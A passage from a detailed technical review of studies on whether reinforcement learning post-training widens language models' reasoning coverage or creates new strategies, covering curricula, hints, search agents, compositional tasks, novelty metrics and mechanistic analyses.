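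Prakash and Buvanesh ran two of the methods for about five times as long, without success. But each step of those methods also took about five times as long, so the extra time may not have included many more updates. The result is better evidence that extra computing time didn't help than that thousands more steps wouldn't help.

Mixing in an equal number of networks with five branches of five points solved the problem without a change to the algorithm. Another model trained only on these smaller networks reached about 65% on the large ones, so most of the skill carried over without practice on the hard task. Two other easy sets did not help. On networks with two branches of five points, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. On networks with five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of links and never needed to go back and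 try another branch.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In its simplified setting, large gaps between difficulty levels lead to long plateaus and abrupt learning. When the gaps are smaller, a model that is still improving at one level already sometimes succeeds at the next, which shortens the plateaus.

### Hints and worked solutions

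Hints help more directly. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to use tools on visual problems, adds expert-written hints when the model fails on a hard example. It then removes the hints from the question before updating the weights, so the model learns to produce the same solution without them.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that combining worked solutions with a curriculum extends coverage. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for three rounds each. In each round, they first had the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times to find the ones it could barely solve or could not solve at all. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model being trained learned to imitate them. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on a range of difficulty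 chosen to include both hard problems and some it could solve.

Averaged over the two AIME sets and MATH500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points compared with the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems in total, and the curriculum models solved 226 of those. Since 350 problems were unsolved at the end, the curriculum models must also have failed 38 that the starting models could solve. The number of unsolved problems still fell for all five models. On Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary reinforcement learning reached higher coverage than the curriculum on AIME 2025 and MATH500.

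The starting scores raise doubts about how much of the improvement came from new reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 10% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts in this study, while NVIDIA's much smaller starting model, also from DeepSeek, solved 70% with the same number of attempts in Wu and colleagues' test. A tight token limit or a problem with the answer format could explain such a low score, and training might have removed that obstacle instead of teaching new mathematics. Token limits can greatly affect results. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising one model's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems that counted as hard from 33.1% to 10.6%.

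The counts are not fully consistent either. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the problem-by-problem count lists 86.

Cai and colleagues did not report a version trained only on the teacher's solutions, so their results cannot separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning. They do show what further rounds added on the 1,948 training problems:

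| Starting model | Unsolved at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 71 | 58 | 48 |

The first two models made nearly all their improvement in the first round, even though each later round brought new teacher solutions. Only Qwen3-8B kept solving more of its training problems.

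### Tools and interaction depth

A model that can search for information has another way to reach an answer. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai et al., April 2026) varied both the number of attempts, $k$, and the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each attempt, $T$. Its measure, pass@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds within $T$ rounds. The number of rounds matters for questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the model first has to find out who the director is.

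They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, half of them "bridge" questions like this one and half comparisons between two things. GRPO ran for 1,000 steps, but with only 16 rollouts per step, so the whole run used fewer rollouts than four of NVIDIA's steps. Another copy of the model imitated expert searches for the same 200 questions. The table gives the number of test questions, out of 100 of each kind, that the models solved within 64 attempts and up to five rounds:

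| Questions | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Gained by reinforcement learning | Lost by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 84 | 89 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 85 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 73 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the trained model was slightly worse on the first try (33.5% against 36.3%) but better when given about four or more attempts. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do, while imitation reduced it.

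These numbers are small, though. If training had no effect on coverage, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Combining the two kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. On the mathematics questions, which were not part of the training, three questions were gained and three were lost, for no net gain. And 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, so the starting model may have been able to solve some of the gained questions.

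The search tool made a much larger difference than training. Without it, the starting model solved 3 of the 100 bridge questions. It solved 67 with one round of searching, 76 with two, and 77 with five. Training raised the two-round result to 80 but did not make longer chains of searches useful. On the five questions gained, the starting model had already found the right first paragraph but failed to use it properly for the next search. The researchers attribute the improvement to the model choosing more often among strategies it already had.

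Between steps 850 and 1,000, the number of solved bridge questions rose from 78 to 81, although the average training reward showed no upward trend. The late steps may have helped, but a gain of three questions is too small to rule out noise.

### Whether component skills predict success

A model may never solve a problem because it lacks a necessary skill, or because it has all the skills but never combines them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* suggests that training can fix the second case. In its experiments, models that already knew individual functions learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, including in longer combinations than they had trained on. The ability also carried over to another task if the model already knew that task's individual skills.

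Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether such component skills predict what training will add. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Each problem combines two to four operations and uses both kinds. Qu gave three small models different preparation and then trained each with GRPO for 150 updates. The figures are the percentage of 150 test problems solved within 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning:

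| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 combined examples | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, then 100 combined examples | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |

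After practicing the operations separately, all three models performed each one almost perfectly but never solved a test problem that combined them. Two of the models then learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The third, Gemma, had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began, and those few successes were enough for it to learn.

In the opposite case, the models that learned rotation and then saw 300 combined examples still failed almost every test of the addition step by itself. But they sometimes used the step correctly within a full solution, and reinforcement learning improved them considerably. The component test therefore missed a skill they had. Qu concludes that component skills have not been shown to predict anything beyond what full successes predict.

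Knowing both operations may still make the first success easier to obtain. With 100 combined examples, the models that knew both began to solve some problems, while those that knew only rotation did not. The two failures after separate practice are also weak evidence about prolonged training, because a run longer than 150 updates would have given those models more chances to find a first success.

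### How much was due to longer training

One possible objection to all these cases is that longer training only reinforced crucial information that came from outside the model. This is most convincing for the curriculum models, which imitated a teacher's complete solutions, and for the search agents, which could look up facts they didn't know. The Manufactoria tests provided much less information. They showed which failed programs were closer to working, but the model wrote every program itself. The smaller networks in the path-finding task also contained no answers to the larger ones.

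Extra steps alone were not enough. Training that rewarded only full success stalled on HAS, and PREPEND stayed at zero even with partial credit. The warm-up was not enough on HAS either, since almost no programs passed every test when it ended. The model learned to solve the puzzles over the next several hundred steps, so continued training was necessary there, although saved successes or feedback could shorten it. The other studies give much weaker evidence that long training was necessary. Two of the three models with round-by-round results made most of their curriculum gains early, and the late gain in the agent study was only three questions.

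NVIDIA's long runs also gave partial credit on programming tasks and some puzzles, and their 96 types of puzzle offered many chances for practice on one problem to help with another. ProRL's gains on puzzles that its starting model rarely solved may therefore have depended on the rewards and the choice of problems as well as on thousands of training steps.

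## Whether the trained model reasons in new ways

A model that solves a problem for the first time may have found a new method, or it may be applying a familiar one more reliably. NVIDIA's post on ProRL v2 lists "creative and novel solutions" among its findings. Counts of gained and lost problems can't confirm that the solutions are novel, because they record only whether each answer was correct.

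### What counts as a new strategy

A "new strategy" can mean a solution to a problem the model had never solved. To show this, researchers must give the original and trained models many attempts at the problem and rule out answer format, token limits and lucky guesses as explanations for the difference. The Manufactoria programs that a model abruptly learned to write are new in this sense, whether or not they use new methods.

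New reasoning can also mean that the trained model uses a method the starting model does not. To show this, researchers have to sort solutions by method and draw enough of them from the starting model that a method is unlikely to be missing by chance. They also need a control, because two batches of answers from the same model rarely contain exactly the same methods. A new method does not necessarily let the model solve new problems. For example, the model might switch from trial and error to algebra on an easy problem that the starting model could already solve.

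A third possibility is that the model combines familiar steps in a new way. To show this, researchers must identify the steps, check that the starting model can perform each one separately, and show that it almost never combines them. Qu expects such learning to raise success both on the first try and over many attempts, whereas making existing solutions more likely mostly helps when the model gets few attempts. Nobody can list every combination of steps that a large model saw in pretraining, so the best evidence comes from artificial tasks.

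### Overlap with pretraining text

NVIDIA's evidence for novelty is that ProRL's outputs have less "n-gram overlap with pretraining data" (an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words). NVIDIA takes this to indicate "true innovation rather than rote memorization". Its post gives no figures and does not name the overlap measure or the text used for comparison. *Scaling Up RL* does not mention n-gram overlap.

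The Creativity Index, from *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), is one such measure. For a given L, it calculates the share of a text's words that are not part of any run of at least L words found in a large collection of web text. It then adds up these shares for a range of values of L. A passage copied from the collection scores zero.

A score like this measures wording, which can vary while the reasoning stays the same. The same solution can open with "Let x be the number of apples" or "Call the apple count x". Any solution with unusual numbers will also contain phrases that nobody has published, such as "4,817 divided by 31 is about 155", but an original proof can consist mostly of stock phrases. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the index for phrase-level originality and other metrics for larger structures.

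The result can also depend on the lengths chosen. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compared film plots written by people with those written by language models. The difference in their scores became negligible when L ranged from 5 to 11 instead of 5 to 7.

The overlap result in ProRL is also hard to interpret. Alibaba has not published the pretraining data of its Qwen models, so any comparison has to use a substitute. The starting model learned its style of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which older web text would not contain. Training on 96 types of puzzle could also by itself make a model's text less like ordinary web pages. Lower overlap is some evidence that the model is not reciting memorised solutions, but it is very weak evidence that its methods are new.

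### Methods before and after training

Cheng and colleagues directly compared the methods Qwen3-14B used before and after their 200 steps of training on mathematics. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and drew 16 answers per question from both versions. A language model described the main method of each answer, then grouped the descriptions with no labels showing which version had written each answer. A second language model checked the results. Differences in notation or arithmetic did not count as different methods, and a method counted even if the answer was wrong.

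After training, the mean number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. It fell on all six benchmarks, and most in programming. One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. Eight of the starting model's answers used binary search, six compared pairs of numbers in nested loops, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

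Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers (12.7%) used a method that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. One task was to find where one pattern occurs close to another in a text. All 16 of the starting model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

Sixteen answers are weak evidence that the starting model never uses a method. A method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them, and one that doesn't appear could still have a rate of up to about 17%. Cheng and colleagues did not report how often a second batch from the starting model would contain methods missing from the first, but a rough calculation suggests this could happen often. Suppose the model uses one method 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each. Sixteen answers then contain 3.24 methods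 on average, the same as the measured figure, and about 9% of the answers in a new batch use a method missing from the first. With eight rarer methods at 2% each, this rises to about 12%. Ordinary variation between batches could therefore account for most of the 12.7%.

The pattern-matching example is harder to explain by chance. Even if the starting model used binary search in 17% of its answers, fewer than one in 100,000 batches of 16 answers would contain 11 or more that used it. Training clearly made the method more common on that question, but the starting model may well have used it already.

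### Wider coverage without new methods

Cheng and colleagues also tested their models on BoxNet, the planning puzzle on which ProRL had its most lasting gain. The model has to plan the moves that bring coloured boxes to their targets. These are the results on 100 puzzles:

| Starting model and training data | Pass@1 before (%) | Pass@1 after (%) | Pass@1024 before (%) | Pass@1024 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
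| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics and programming | 3.8 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, mathematics | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

This gain did not require a prolonged run. The 200 training steps used about as many rollouts as 400 of NVIDIA's steps, and none of the training problems were puzzles. ProRL's lead on BoxNet was similar in size, at 14.7 points after 16,384 attempts.

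The Gemma model's coverage widened while its accuracy fell. It gave 1,011 correct answers to 14 puzzles that its starting model had never solved, but 2,819 fewer correct answers than the starting model on the 16 puzzles that both could solve. Of the 1,011, 749 were for a single puzzle with three boxes, one of which has to make an intermediate stop. In one pair of answers that the researchers compared, both plans were in a valid format but the starting model's plan delivered only one box, so better formatting does not explain that difference.

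To explain such results, Cheng and colleagues treat an answer as the product of two stages. The model first picks a strategy $z$ and then writes an answer $y$ using it:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

Training makes the model more likely to use strategies that work on the training problems, both on those problems and on similar ones. If training runs to completion with a vanishingly small KL penalty, the model uses only the strategies with the most support from related training problems when it faces a new problem, in the same proportions to one another as before training.

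Suppose the starting model picks strategy A 89.9% of the time, B 10% and C 0.1%, and training eliminates A while keeping the ratio of B to C the same. The probability of C rises to 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. If only C works on a problem and the model always carries it out correctly, pass@256 rises from 23% to 92%. On a problem where only A works, pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to zero. Coverage of a whole benchmark can therefore rise or fall, depending on how many problems of each kind it contains, even though training adds no new strategies.

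Cheng and colleagues' results also show how much coverage depends on very rare successes. The mathematics-trained Qwen model failed to solve two AIME 2024 problems that the starting model had solved, one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two problems that the starting model had not, one 24 times and the other once.

The theory shows that coverage can widen without new strategies. It can't show that none arose, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies. The researchers sorted answers by method on other benchmarks but not on BoxNet, so nobody knows whether the model solved the new puzzles by planning in a different way.

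Some of the losses are easier to interpret, such as one on a programming problem where the task is to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. A program that compares every pair takes too long. The starting model solved the problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first. After training on mathematics and programming, the model had in practice stopped using this efficient method, and every program it wrote ran out of time.

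### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual choices that make a trained model more accurate. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 460 steps, using about as many rollouts as the main run by Yue and colleagues. They then had the starting model write solutions, and at every position they compared its top choice for the next token with the trained model's. The starting model sampled the token as usual if the top choices matched; otherwise, the program inserted the trained model's top choice.

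The two models disagreed at only about 4% of positions. These are the results on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts each:

| How the solution was written | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model alone | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Starting model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| Same opening, with the starting model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.74 | 36.67 |
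| Trained model's top choice at each disagreement | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| Trained model alone | 19.32 | 40.00 |

Transferring these choices recovered 90.5% of the gain in first-try accuracy. The trained model began every solution with "Alright", and that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Replacing the later choices with the starting model's preference at the same kind of position lowered accuracy from 18.44% to 14.74%. The content of the choices therefore mattered, not just that the model stopped sampling at random there.

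Simple rules did not work as a substitute. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing that word into the starting model's solutions at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.48%. In the successful solutions to problems the starting model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, including many paraphrases. A text-overlap measure would register such changes even if the solution method stayed the same.

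The "few decisions" in the paper's subtitle still come to about 240 tokens per solution. Many of them may be choices that the starting model sometimes makes. If it gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, it picks the less likely one about a third of the time at the temperature used here. Zhang and colleagues also found that the starting model was usually uncertain at the positions where training had changed its probabilities most. But even if the starting model makes each choice one time in three, it would produce a solution that depends on 20 of them only about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

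The experiment also tested whether training merely sharpens the starting model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues sampled whole solutions from the starting model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which strongly favours the most likely ones. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after training, and brought no consistent gain on AIME. The sampling method may partly explain the AIME result, because it left more of those solutions without a final answer. Still, the most likely solutions are not always correct, and the rewards provide information about which to prefer.

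With 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the starting model. Only the lead over the trained model is statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say these results do not establish that training created new reasoning paths. The results do suggest that a model could keep most of the accuracy gained in training without losing so much variety.

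### Formatting and reasoning inside the model

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks this activity down into features that people can try to interpret. The researchers trained one autoencoder on 13 checkpoints of the model together, from step 0 to step 600, so that they could follow the same features through training.

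About ten features accounted for most of the change. Those that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic signs, mathematical markup and breaks between steps. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. The starting model matched the trained model's score, within the margin of error, when the researchers artificially strengthened these features in it.

That score required the right answer in the right format. The study therefore also reports a lenient score, which ignores the format, and the share of answers with the required tags:

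| Model | Right answer in the right format | Right answer in any format | Used the required tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model with strengthened features | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After 600 steps | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Most of the early improvement was thus in formatting. But these measurements can't rule out new methods, because the researchers tracked the features at the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its solution, and the autoencoder left about half of the variation in activity unexplained.

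The study's 29 problems that training fixed came from a test of another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The researchers chose problems that it got wrong when it always took its most likely token, but it solved them in 23.5% of sampled attempts on average. Problems like these show how training improves reliability, but they are far too easy to show whether training can add a solution the starting model lacks.

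Progress in the longer run had levelled off, and the researchers traced this to their schedule, which had reduced the learning rate almost to zero. They restarted from the plateau with a constant learning rate and trained for 2,000 more steps. The lenient score rose from 0.300 to 0.408, the strict score from 0.050 to 0.408, and the use of tags from 0.108 to 0.983.

The strict score is roughly the lenient score multiplied by the share of answers with tags. If only the formatting had improved, the strict score would have reached about $0.300 \times 0.983 = 0.295$. Formatting alone could therefore account for about two thirds of the 0.358 increase, and the rest required more correct answers.

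Even the gain of 0.108 in correct answers is uncertain. The study's table labels the 0.300 row "base", and that row's other scores are close to the starting model's rather than to those after 600 steps. The comparison seems to cover all of training instead of only the 2,000 steps after the plateau. This makes little difference to the lenient score, which was 0.308 after 600 steps, but it exaggerates how much formatting improved after the restart. The scores are also consistent with a test set of about 120 problems, which would make the gain about 13 problems. If the two evaluations were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

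The restart is modest evidence that a plateau can come from the training schedule and that reasoning can improve after formatting has improved. It is not evidence that the model learned new methods, because the researchers did not test how many of the additional problems the starting model could solve with repeated attempts.

### New combinations of familiar steps

The strongest evidence for a new way of reasoning comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (July 2026), which used a task where a program can check every step. The model has to reduce a string of letters to a single target letter by replacing groups of letters according to fixed rules. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The researchers pretrained a small model from scratch on chains of single replacements, so they knew it had never seen a shortcut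 that turns "bae" directly into "a".

They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only correctly formatted solutions that ended in the target letter. Solutions were limited to 256 tokens, which was too short for the step-by-step route on the harder problems. The starting model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

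It did so by merging steps. Early in training, successful solutions consisted mostly of single replacements. Valid shortcuts began to increase at about iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single replacements by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts the model used were ones it had found at earlier checkpoints. Almost none of this would have appeared if training had stopped after a few thousand iterations. That supports the ProRL team's general point about duration, although this small model's iterations are not comparable with NVIDIA's steps.

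Training the model only to imitate its own successful solutions worked less well than GRPO. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules. The reward did not check individual steps, so a solution could succeed despite an invalid step, and the model learned to copy that step too. GRPO also learned from failed solutions, where invalid shortcuts were more common, and so made those shortcuts less likely.

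The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time, using made-up names for the gates so it couldn't rely on what it already knew about logic. This starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. Every solution used a valid shortcut. The researchers also tested a shortcut that no training problem had required, and the model applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

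Here the steps were familiar and the combinations were practically absent before training, so the result meets both conditions for the third kind of novelty. However, the model learned a shorter route. The token limit made the problems hard, and the starting model might have solved many of them one step at a time with a higher limit.

The ability to combine steps also depended on pretraining. Shortcuts emerged only if the pretraining data contained sustained runs of reductions. Shortcuts hardly appeared when the same share of reductions was scattered among other moves. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen some worked examples of combined problems. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*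 (2026), practising separate skills was not enough to teach a model to combine them. These results conflict with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, where models learned to combine functions they had practised separately. One possible reason is that its large pretrained model had already seen many other examples of combining steps.

With such a foundation, models can go beyond the patterns they have practised. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented solutions to the Countdown number puzzle as trees of operations and found that trained models succeeded with tree shapes they had not seen in training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, which appeared in 2025, compared the structure of solutions in a familiar setting (problems with up to 10 operations) and a new one (11 to 20 operations).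 The models mostly reused familiar structures on the shorter problems and produced more new structures on the longer problems.

Models have had much more trouble with mathematics problems that need a different approach from the one they practiced in training. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on problems that a standard method solves and tested them on related problems that need another strategy. Accuracy improved on the standard problems but stayed near zero on the related ones in most settings.
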